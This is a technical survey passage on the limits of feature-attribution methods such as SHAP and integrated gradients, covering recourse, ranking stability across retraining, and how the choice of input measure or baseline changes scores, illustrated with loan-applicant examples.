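1. In a given region, a model with n features has n weights and one constant, so n + 1 numbers describe it.
2. Weak dependence means that the method turns these n + 1 numbers into n scores. Two different models must therefore end up with the same scores.
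3. The recovery rule uses only the scores and x, so it returns the same output for both models at every x in the region.
4. Two linear functions that agree throughout an open region have the same weights and the same constant, so the models were not different after all.

The method still fails if the baseline is in another region, because the rule would then have to recover the difference between the two regions' constants from the scores, which in general don't contain it.

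Step 2 has a gap. Because n + 1 real numbers can be packed into n without losing anything, for example by interleaving their decimal digits, the proof doesn't rule out a method with absurd scores. The step is sound if the scores must vary continuously with the weights and the constant, as they would in any sensible method. Even then, the derivative meets both demands on networks without biases, on linear models, and whenever the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

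Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that jumps to zero when only one feature exceeds 1. A continuous model gives the same numbers:

f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1).

When both features are below 1 this equals x₁ + 3x₂, and when both are above 1 it equals 3x₁ + x₂. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Effect of one more unit of x₁, x₂ |
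|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3, 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3, 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3, 1 |

The model is a sum of one-feature functions, so every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, including Baseline Shapley, gives the same scores. Srinivas and Fleuret find the ranking at (1.5, 1.5) counter-intuitive because the output there is more sensitive to x₁, but most of the rise from zero to that point came from x₂. A user who wants to divide the whole rise between the features needs completeness and has to accept scores that change within a region. The derivative is better for finding the effect of a small further change in a feature, although the derivatives need not add up to the whole rise.

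Srinivas and Fleuret keep both properties by giving up the restriction to one score per feature. For a network with biases b₁, b₂, … they show that

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

and they report the input derivatives together with every term of the second sum. All these numbers are constant within a region, and with x they recover the output exactly. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets zero and the constant 1 at the front gets the entire output. That is accurate, but it would not help a loan applicant much to hear that a constant inside the network produced the score. Two networks that compute the same function can also divide the second sum differently among their biases, so the method loses implementation invariance.

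For images, they merge all the terms into one map, called FullGrad, and acknowledge that this map can no longer have both properties. On ImageNet photographs, FullGrad was better than four other methods at finding pixels whose removal barely changes the output. The same way of merging the terms did not suit another test, in which a method selects pixels to delete to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

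### Helpful directions and continuity

A rejected applicant may want to know what to change rather than what the scores add up to. Researchers call a feasible change that leads to a better decision *recourse*. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) examine the consequences of requiring attributions to provide recourse.

They suppose that a user can move their input by at most some distance δ and would be satisfied with any input y that improves the decision enough. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever such a y is within reach, the vector of scores points from x towards one of them:

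φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0.

The vector may point in any helpful direction and have any length, and users who can't reach a better decision may receive any scores. Fokkema and colleagues also want the method to be *robust*, meaning that φ(x) changes continuously with x, so that nearly identical users don't get very different advice. They assume neither completeness nor linearity, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility results cover only methods that satisfy both.

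Their running example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. We can reduce it to one feature x, the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the website accepts a picture if x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.5.

| | x ≤ −1 | −1 < x < −½ | −½ ≤ x ≤ ½ | ½ < x < 1 | x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |
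| Boundary within reach | already past it | left only | left and right | right only | already past it |
| Permitted score | may be zero | negative | negative or positive, never zero | positive | may be zero |

The score is negative just to the left of −½ and positive just to the right of ½. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between −½ and ½, however the method computes it. Every user in that interval can get their picture accepted, but a score of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

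The conflict depends on how far users can move. If they could change x by less than 1, those in the middle could not get accepted, and the score could pass through zero there. If they could change it by 2 or more, everyone could reach the right-hand boundary, and "make the background lighter" would be good advice for all of them. The demands clash only between these limits. The general theorem is similar in that, for any δ and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is *some* continuous model on which every method fails. With many features, the proof places a one-dimensional function like this one along a line through the input space. Many models, including linear ones, cause no conflict, but Fokkema and colleagues expect most model classes used in practice to contain some that do, since adding a single squared feature to a linear model is enough.

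Two known methods fail on simple functions of one feature. SmoothGrad, which averages the derivative over random perturbations of the input, gives x² the score 2x. This is zero at x = 0, even though moving x in either direction would raise the output. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives e^(−x²) the score e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. A user at a large positive x who wants a lower output has to increase x further, but the negative score points back towards the peak. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score, so every complete method with this baseline gives the same misleading score.

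The profile pictures produced a similar failure. For one rejected photo, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME pointed to a useful change. For another photo, none of the tested methods did, including SHAP. Each gave all pixels nearly the same score, which at most suggests lightening or darkening the whole picture, and that does not improve the contrast.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because someone who asks for recourse needs recourse above all. A method can then point to the nearest acceptable input. This always provides recourse if any is available, but photos at −0.01 and 0.01 get opposite advice. The jump happens at a single point, and in general the inputs with more than one nearest acceptable input form a set of measure zero, at least when the goal is simply to be accepted. However, a whole neighbourhood of users lies close to each jump, and in extreme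 cases every user is close to one.

Another solution is to restrict the model so that the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves continuously with x, but few useful classifiers are that simple. Explaining the decision in terms of more abstract features can also help if the model is linear in them. For the photo, one such feature might be contrast.

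They also suggest returning a set of attributions that covers many or all of the helpful directions. The user in the middle would learn that either a darker or a lighter background would work. An option still appears suddenly at −½, where the right-hand boundary comes within reach, but nobody's advice reverses. The drawback is that the user gets several vectors of scores instead of one and has to choose between them.

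### Rankings that survive retraining

Banks also retrain their models, and the explanation may change even when the customers and the accuracy stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by the independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (May 2026), studies this problem for rankings of features by their importance to a whole model. Importance can be measured, for instance, by the average absolute SHAP value over all customers.

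The trouble comes from *collinear* features, which carry nearly the same information. Suppose annual income x₁ and monthly take-home pay x₂, suitably scaled, are equal for every past customer. The models 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ then make identical predictions for those customers. A marginal value function makes income three times as important as pay in the first model and a third as important in the second.

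Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to be

- *faithful*: if feature j is more important than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k;
- *stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that retraining might produce;
- *total*: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The last property, "complete", means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and has nothing to do with scores adding up. The proof assumes the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a collinear group, some model ranks them one way and another model ranks them the other way. A complete ranking must put either income or pay first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for the model in which pay is more important, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. If it puts pay first, it is unfaithful to the other model.

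The contradiction follows from the definitions and the premise alone, and faithfulness and stability are enough to produce it. One model requires income to rank above pay and the other requires the reverse, so no single ranking, total or not, can be faithful to both. Under the stated definition, even a tie is unfaithful to both models. The paper's slogan "pick two" makes sense only if faithfulness merely forbids ranking the less important feature higher. Caraker and colleagues rely on this weaker reading when they count a tie as no error. Under that reading, the contradiction requires all three demands, and reporting ties resolves it.

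The result depends mainly on its premise, which Caraker and colleagues derive for two features that are interchangeable in the data, provided that the training procedure favours neither. Swapping the features' roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. This requires that the two features differ in importance in the original model, which Caraker and colleagues admit they argue only informally.

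High correlation between two features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In a breast-cancer data set, two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. It is uncertain how large the difference in importance must be to prevent swaps. For simulated features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one of the paper's tables gives a swap rate of 48% and another gives zero.

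The choice of value function also matters. With a conditional value function, income and pay get equal scores in both of the models above, because knowing one means knowing the other. Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional SHAP does not escape the problem when two features have equal causal effects, but this again requires a model in which the conditional scores differ. They tested this with the "interventional" mode of a SHAP software package, which uses a marginal value function. They acknowledge that the test is not definitive, and it is hardly evidence about a conditional value function.

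They checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The formal version contains 305 theorems and lemmas, about 80 of which have proofs of five lines or more. Formalizing the work exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. For the impossibility theorem, the Lean proof confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions and the Rashomon property, which a careful reader can check in a minute. It cannot establish that a bank's models have that property, or that the definitions capture what the bank means by a faithful ranking.

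Other theorems in the paper rest on further assumptions about how training works, and their predictions don't always match the experiments. One concerns boosted trees, models that add up many decision trees trained in sequence. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the verified formula makes the favoured one 5.3 times as important as the other, but in the experiments the trees used it only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often. Caraker and colleagues describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

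How often rankings change in practice therefore has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public data sets. In the breast-cancer data, 37% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Part of this came from giving each retrained model a different split into training and test data. When they held the split fixed and changed only the random seed, the share fell to 23%. A bank with a fully deterministic training procedure would see no changes until it altered its data or settings.

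In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) found much less disagreement about the most important feature. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets, one of house prices and one of wine ratings, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. SHAP gave two of these models different top features for the same input in 10 to 12% of cases, and LIME did so in 3% or fewer. In most of the SHAP disagreements, at least one model was no more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, so SHAP itself may have caused many of them. Two data sets are too few to settle the matter, and features further down the list may well swap more often. Still, the 68% is not a reason to expect a new top feature after most retrainings.

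Caraker and colleagues propose training perhaps 25 models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance over them and reporting a tie where the difference between two features is not statistically significant. This remedy, called DASH, doesn't change the deployed model. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging reduced the flip rate within collinear groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

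Some pairs of features need far more models. In the breast-cancer data, perimeter and area swapped order in 45% of comparisons with single models, 45% with averages of ten and 30% with averages of 25. The reported rate for averages of 50 is zero, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so this may compare the full set with itself. By their own formula, reducing the rate for that pair to 5% would take about 120 models. Averages are almost never exactly equal, so the ties come from the significance test. Failing to detect a difference does not show that two features are equally important.

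Another drawback of averaging is that the result describes the models that training tends to produce rather than the one that made the decision. This is an improvement for someone studying which features the data support. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. But for notices that explain a refusal of credit, they recommend the averaged ranking, so a lender would name income and debt-to-income ratio jointly as the main reasons. Some training methods keep one of two collinear features and ignore the other. If the lender's model ignores debt-to-income ratio, the joint notice is stable under retraining but gives the applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal.

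## Why complete and linear attributions can hide how a model behaves

An attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity and still not tell a loan applicant whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for a broad group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and published the theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. Unless the user knows something more about the model, the scores may be no better than random guessing for working out its local behaviour.

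### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose the bank explains an applicant's score, and the applicant wants to know how the score would change if their income changed by at most δ and nothing else did. Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. For recourse, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income throughout that range, and the alternative that it falls. For a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant when the feature changes within the range, and the alternative that it varies by a significant amount.

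The user looks at the scores and applies some rule h, which returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule can be as clever as the user likes and may use the scores of all the features. Two numbers describe how well it works:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(x, f)) over all models f for which the null hypothesis is true,

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(x, f)) over all models f for which the alternative is true.

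Sensitivity and specificity here are worst cases over models, whereas in medicine they are usually averages over patients. A specificity of 0.9 therefore means that the rule accepts a true null hypothesis with probability at least 0.9, whichever model the bank uses. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" to mean ignoring the scores and rejecting the null hypothesis with probability p, which gives a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p.

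Their theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem uses "linear" in a weaker sense, which constrains only models without interactions. It assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as it does for neural networks whose units replace negative values with zero. It also assumes that the input measure puts some probability outside the range the user asks about. With a single baseline, this means that the reference applicant's income differs from the applicant's by more than δ.

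### Bending the model outside the range

The proof is easiest to follow when the model has a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score:

φ = f(x) − (average of f under μ).

The user's question concerns f only between x − δ and x + δ, but the average depends on f wherever the input measure places probability. Changing f only outside that range can therefore change the score without changing the answer.

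Let x = 0 and δ = 0.2, and let the input measure be uniform on [−1, 1]. The model f(z) = z has an output of 0 at the explained input and an average of 0, so its score is 0. The score of f(z) = −z is also 0, although raising the feature has the opposite effect. Now take a model that is zero up to a distance of 0.2 and falls with slope 3.125 beyond it on each side:

f(z) = −3.125 × max(0, |z| − 0.2).

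The average of max(0, |z| − 0.2) is the integral of z − 0.2 from 0.2 to 1, which is 0.32. The average output is therefore −3.125 × 0.32 = −1, and the score is 0 − (−1) = 1. The feature receives this score even though changing it by up to 0.2 would not affect the output. In general, a slope of c/0.32 gives a score of c. If c is negative, the model rises on both sides instead of falling.

Adding the same bend to z or −z raises their scores by 1 as well, and leaves them unchanged between −0.2 and 0.2.

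| Behaviour between −0.2 and 0.2 | Score without the bend | Score with the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 |
| Falls with slope 1 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem follows from the last column. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises, and let p be the probability that the user's rule rejects it when the score is 1. The model in the top row satisfies the null hypothesis, which the rule accepts with probability 1 − p, so the specificity is at most 1 − p. The model in the bottom row satisfies the alternative, and the rule rejects the null hypothesis with probability p, so the sensitivity is at most p. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − sensitivity.

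A rule that uses no randomness does even worse, because p is then 0 or 1, so either its sensitivity or its specificity is 0. The obvious rule is to conclude that the output rises with income if income has a positive score. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 0, because a suitable bend can give a rising model a score of −1 and a falling model a score of 1.

Adding features to the model doesn't help the user tell whether its output rises or falls with income. In a model without interactions, linearity gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone, so bending the income function doesn't change any other feature's score. The user then sees the same full list of scores in both cases. Knowing the model's output for the applicant doesn't help either, since the bent models in the table all return 0 at x = 0.

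### Recourse, spurious features and the plain derivative

An applicant can misread the sign of a score even if the model is a straight line. With f(z) = z and the same input measure, an applicant at −0.5 gets a score of −0.5. The score is negative because the applicant is below average, but increasing the applicant's value would still raise the output. Someone who knew the model was linear could recover the slope by dividing the score by the applicant's difference from the average, −0.5 / −0.5 = 1. This fails for an applicant exactly at the average, and also when the model may not be linear.

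A spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, may affect the output even if its score is zero, as the feature does in f(z) = z at x = 0. It may also have a large score but make no difference near that X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues warn in particular against inferring from a near-zero integrated-gradients score that the model doesn't use the feature near x.

Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy the dummy axiom, so they give a score of exactly zero to any feature that never affects the output. If the watermark's score is not zero, and computational error doesn't explain it, an auditor can still conclude that the model responds to watermarks on some inputs. A hospital may find that worrying even if the watermark didn't influence this patient's result.

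The theorem does not apply to the plain derivative, because the derivative is not complete. If the model is a straight line from x − δ to x + δ, the derivative at x gives the correct answer to both kinds of question, so specificity and sensitivity are both 1. In the table above, the derivatives are 1, 0 and −1 with or without the bend. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the derivative at x = 2 is zero, which violates Sensitivity(a) but correctly describes the effect of small changes there.

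If the model isn't linear over a range, its derivative at one point can have the wrong sign for the overall change across that range. For f(z) = z − 0.01 × sin(200z), the derivative at 0 is −1, although the output rises from about −0.19 at z = −0.2 to about 0.19 at z = 0.2. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the derivative as easy to compute but informative only very close to the input x.

### What the theorem does not claim

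Two papers from 2026 describe the theorem as a contradiction between axioms. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". According to Sarpong and Commey, it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands at once, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix. Their theorem assumes a method with both properties, so it doesn't show that the properties are incompatible, and it would apply to nothing if they were. It also doesn't explain why methods disagree. All complete and linear methods give identical scores on the models in the proof, so SHAP and integrated gradients mislead the user in the same way there. Taimeskhanov and Garreau correctly summarize the result as showing that, under very general assumptions, a user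 can't conclude from a large positive score that the feature is important for the prediction.

The misreading could lead a bank to abandon completeness or linearity unnecessarily. It can keep both and learn about local behaviour in some other way, for instance by running the model on altered inputs. Sarpong and Commey also argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to retain. This is partly true, since a method whose scores reveal local behaviour for every model in such a rich class must lack completeness or linearity. But the conflict is between these two axioms and a task, and the usual lists of axioms don't include the task. Caraker and colleagues' own theorem about rankings doesn't depend on their mistaken claim.

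### Worst cases, averages and trained networks

The theorem concerns only the worst models, and its proof needs just one misleading model on each side. A bank whose models never bend in this way might therefore find the scores reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues argue that for every model a rule is right about, there is an equally simple one it is wrong about, so a general preference for simple models doesn't exclude the misleading ones. Excluding them requires more specific knowledge of the model, which the theorem assumes the user doesn't have.

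Some realistic restrictions make little difference. Suppose the output is a probability of repayment and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The score is then bounded, because the average must lie between 0 and 1. But 80% of the input measure lies outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and the model's average output there can still be anything between 0 and 1. A model that rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 within the range can therefore have any score between −0.4 and 0.4, and so can one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 or stays flat at 0.5.

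A limit on the model's steepness doesn't help at x = 0 either. Let the slope be a within the range, b to the right of it and c to the left. The score is then

φ = 0.16 × (c − b).

The score does not depend on a, the only slope the user asked about. If the three slopes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the score's sign is wrong half the time. The local slope has some influence at other inputs. At x = 0.6, again with a range of 0.2 on each side, the score is 0.12a − 0.01b + 0.49c. If the slopes are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, its sign is wrong about 42% of the time.

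Percentages like these depend on how one samples the models, and a bank obtains its model by training, which favours some shapes over others. Experiments on trained networks are therefore a better response to the objection. Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and integrated-gradients scores. They then compared the scores with how the networks behaved when a feature changed. For recourse, they checked whether the output rose or fell, and for spurious features, whether it changed at all.

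Each cut-off for the score gives a rule with its own rates of true positives and true negatives. Plotting these rates for all cut-offs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful score gives a curve well above it. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the results for SHAP and integrated gradients lie near the diagonal. Their two main examples are recourse on a table of wine-quality measurements and spurious features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

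They also measured accuracy, which is harder to interpret. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, always answering "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at any scores. For this reason, the attribution-based rules sometimes had accuracy above 50%, but they did not beat random guessing on the same data.

These results show that ordinary training can produce networks whose scores are a poor guide to local behaviour, even when no one designs the networks to mislead. They don't show that this happens with every kind of model. Networks trained on the same data set have much in common, so repeated training on one data set is limited evidence about others. The results also depend on how much a feature changes, since a network's output may be nearly linear over a small change and strongly curved over a larger one. Scores for a credit model made up of a few smooth effects might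 well be a better guide to its local behaviour.

### Did SHAP promise local information?

A defender of SHAP can accept all of this and answer that SHAP was never meant to describe local behaviour. In the flat-model example, the applicant's output is 1 above the average. The model has only one feature, so that feature must account for the whole difference, and 1 is the correct score for its contribution.

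The objection is right about what SHAP computes, and the theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues are concerned with how people use them. They argue that tasks such as recourse and detecting spurious features require knowledge of local behaviour. If the bank says "your income added two points", it is explaining part of the difference from the average. The theorem shows that an applicant can't conclude from this score alone that a higher income would add more, though they could easily read it that way.

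Bilodeau and colleagues leave SHAP with a conditional value function to future work. It is complete, but correlated features can share credit even in a model without interactions, so it may not satisfy the weaker linearity property that their theorem assumes. When the features are statistically independent, the conditional and marginal versions agree and the theorem applies to both. The one-feature examples above also hold for both versions, because a single feature has no others to correlate with.

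### Which models leave the scores informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what a user must know about a model for its explanation to be useful. They assume the user knows which class of functions the model belongs to, such as decision trees with at most three levels of splits. The user first learns the output f(x), which rules out every function in the class with a different output at x. The explanation then rules out the remaining functions that would have received a different explanation.

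They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain form a simpler class than before. They measure simplicity by *Rademacher complexity*, a class's ability to fit random labels. One draws n inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the class that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many repetitions. If an explanation doesn't reduce the complexity, the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well as before.

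By this standard, marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at an input x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains an input that shares a value with x. A deep tree can therefore fit the sample using tiny regions that exclude all such inputs, and still have the required scores and average output.

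This extends the earlier theorem to the model's behaviour anywhere, and it holds for every deep tree and every explained input, whereas the earlier proof needs only one pair of misleading models. Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of one-feature functions when each function is a deep tree. For such models, SHAP gives each feature exactly its own function's value minus that function's average. But a user who knows this difference at one income can infer nothing about another income if the function can jump anywhere in between.

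Correlated features can cause problems even for simple models. In one example, two features are always equal in the data, like annual income and suitably scaled monthly pay. The model is constant on each cell of a known grid and has an average output of zero. Marginal SHAP combines one applicant's income with another's pay, so it evaluates the model at inputs that never occur. Changing the model's outputs there can alter the scores without changing the prediction for any real applicant, and the scores are again uninformative. SHAP is informative for functions on the grid when the data cover the whole grid and the sample used to measure complexity is large enough.

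SHAP is also informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, again for large enough samples. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ regions in which its output is constant. If fitting the sample takes all of them, the tree's average output can't be adjusted much. By completeness, that average can be calculated from the scores and f(x), so they rule out some ways of fitting the labels.

Any reduction in complexity, however small, makes an explanation "informative" in this sense, so an informative explanation may still not let an applicant find out whether a higher income would help. A user can also learn something from an explanation that counts as uninformative. Even for the deepest tree, the SHAP scores and f(x) reveal the model's exact average output, which an applicant might want to know. Günther and colleagues call current explanations of this kind "meaningless" unless the developer also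 vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, which goes further than their proofs. They also doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation, but a result about random labels can settle only part of that legal question.

They show that the plain derivative is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function can change direction immediately beside x. Limiting the size of the derivative isn't enough, but also limiting how fast the derivative can change makes it informative. For example, if the derivative is 1 at x and can't change by more than 4 per unit of distance, the output must rise at every point less than a quarter of a unit from x. The bank could also publish each derivative with a radius within which it changes only slowly. Günther and colleagues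 don't analyse integrated gradients, which they think may behave differently because its path covers a larger region.

A limit on curvature also helps with complete methods, as the bound that Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved would suggest. With one feature and a single baseline x′, a direct calculation gives

|φ − f′(x) × (x − x′)| ≤ M × (x − x′)² / 2,

where M is the largest curvature between the two points. If the score is larger in size than the right-hand side, its sign reveals whether the output is rising or falling at x. Suppose that M is 1 and the applicant's income is one unit above the baseline. A score of 0.8 then means that the output is rising at x, while a score of 0.3 leaves the direction open. If the income is three units above the baseline, the score must exceed 4.5 to show that the output is rising. The bank would therefore need both a reliable limit on curvature and a reference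 applicant fairly close to the real one.

When an input measure replaces the baseline, the approximation uses x minus the average input instead of x − x′. This difference is zero for an applicant exactly at the average, so the slope at x does not affect the approximation, however smooth the model is. If the average input is 0, the attribution at x = 0 is therefore 0 for both f(z) = z and f(z) = −z, even though neither function has any curvature.

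## How the input measure changes an attribution

Two analysts can apply the same Shapley formula to the same credit decision and disagree about which features the model uses because they replace absent features differently. There are four common ways to replace them, each suited to a different question.

| Choice | What replaces the absent features | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | The values of one reference applicant | Why does this applicant's score differ from the reference applicant's? |
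| Marginal | Values drawn from past applicants, whatever the known features are | How does the output change, on average, when one enters this applicant's values into the model? |
| Conditional | Values drawn from past applicants who share the known features | How does the expected output change when one learns this applicant's values? |
| Uniform | Values drawn evenly and independently from a range chosen for each feature | How does this output compare with the model's outputs over the whole range, common or rare? |

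Sundararajan and Najmi note that early work on Shapley explanations used a uniform distribution over inputs. It needs no data about applicants, but someone has to choose the range of each feature.

The first two choices are closely related. If the input measure is a sample of past applicants, the marginal scores are the average of the Baseline Shapley scores computed with each past applicant as the baseline. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), a paper on fast computation, derives this from linearity.

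A marginal value function normally takes all the absent values from the same past applicant, so they keep their correlations with each other and lose only their correlations with the known features. Some methods draw each absent value separately, which breaks the remaining correlations too. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes the scores for x₁x₂ when half of all applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average output is ½ when both values come from the same applicant, but ¼ when they come from separate draws, because half of the draws then pair a 0 with a 1. For an applicant at (1, 1), the scores add up to ½ in the first case and ¾ in the second.

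### Does the model use the feature?

Suppose the bank's model is f(x) = x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's income and x₂ is the average income in their neighbourhood. The model takes x₂ as an input, but its output doesn't depend on x₂. Both features follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

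The two value functions differ only when x₂ is the one known feature. The marginal value function then draws x₁ from all past applicants, whose mean income is 0. The conditional value function draws it from people in equally wealthy neighbourhoods, whose mean income is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 0 | 0.8 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
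| Score of x₁ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 0.4 |

In the conditional column, x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.4.

For an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's neighbourhood, the marginal scores give the right answer, which is that it doesn't. The conditional scores attribute 40% of the output to the neighbourhood because anyone who knows it can partly predict the model's output.

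Both sets of scores satisfy the original dummy axiom, which applies to v, not f. In the marginal game, adding x₂ never changes the value of a coalition, so the axiom requires a score of zero. In the conditional game, adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 0.8, so feature 2 is not a dummy and the axiom places no requirement on its score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, resolve the apparent paradox this way for two binary features that are always equal.

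Conditional scores can also be zero for a feature that the model uses. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the same input, the marginal scores are 3 and −2, but the conditional scores are 1 and 0. Living in a wealthy neighbourhood (x₂) lowers this model's output, but it also suggests a high income (x₁), which raises the output. For this applicant, the two effects cancel.

The conditional scores also depend on which features the auditor includes in the explanation. With f(x) = x₁, income scores 1 if the auditor leaves out x₂ and 0.6 if the auditor includes it. If the auditor instead includes nine unused features that always equal income, any one of the ten determines the output, and each scores 0.1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist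 size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a share of the credit, and the other features became relatively less important.

The same effect accounts for an example in which Sundararajan and Najmi find that conditional scores violate linearity. They explain one model using only the feature it depends on, a second model using only a different feature, and the sum of the two models using both features. Linearity holds if all three explanations include both features, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages.

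### Which applicants to compare with

Correlation is not needed for the input measure to change an attribution. Let the model be f(x) = x₁ − x₂², where x₂ is now the applicant's debt, and let the applicant be at (16, 4). If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions agree. The model has no interactions, so completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom already fix the score of debt:

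φ₂ = −4² + (average of x₂²).

If debt is uniformly distributed from 2 to 5, the average of x₂² is (5³ − 2³)/(3 × 3) = 13, and debt's attribution is −3. Extending the range to 8 raises the average to (8³ − 2³)/(3 × 6) = 28 and the attribution to +12. The attribution changes from negative to positive when the upper end of the range passes about 5.7.

The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and more debt lowers the output throughout both ranges. The applicant owes more than most people in the first group and less than most in the second. A score of +12 means that debt lowers this applicant's output less than it lowers the average group member's, but an applicant could easily misread it as meaning that debt helps.

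Using the average applicant as a single baseline would give a different result. The average debt in the narrower group is 3.5, so debt would score −16 + 12.25 = −3.75. Averaging over a group can also hide large differences between individual comparisons. The applicant gets −7 for debt when compared with someone whose debt is 3 and +9 when compared with someone whose debt is 5, but the average of the two is +1.

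Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. If applicants can't change their age, the bank can choose a reference applicant of the same age. Age then scores zero, and the whole difference in output goes to features that the applicant may be able to change. But someone has to choose the baseline, and everyone who reads the scores has to remember it.

### Many Shapley values

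The bank can't use Shapley's theorem to make these choices, because the theorem assumes a fixed value function. Sundararajan and Najmi list several papers that use the theorem to support different methods. Some of these methods retrain the model on every subset of features, some average the model's output over conditional, independent or uniform distributions, and others use a single baseline.

Choosing the conditional approach leaves the scores mostly undetermined until one also chooses a distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that for any input and baseline, some distribution makes the conditional scores arbitrarily close to the Baseline Shapley scores. This happens, for instance, when the features are independent and each almost always takes its baseline value. Knowing the applicant's income then reveals nothing about their debt, which is almost certainly at the baseline.

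Using the past applicants themselves as the distribution fails when features are continuous and matching is exact. If nobody else has exactly this applicant's income or debt, every coalition except the empty one matches only the applicant. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, so all features receive equal scores, whatever the model is.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional method on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three of the features, but the method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. A tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten scores equal. They also tried smoothing, by counting patients as a match if their values differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two thresholds gave different attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to decide how much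 smoothing to use.

### The case for marginal values

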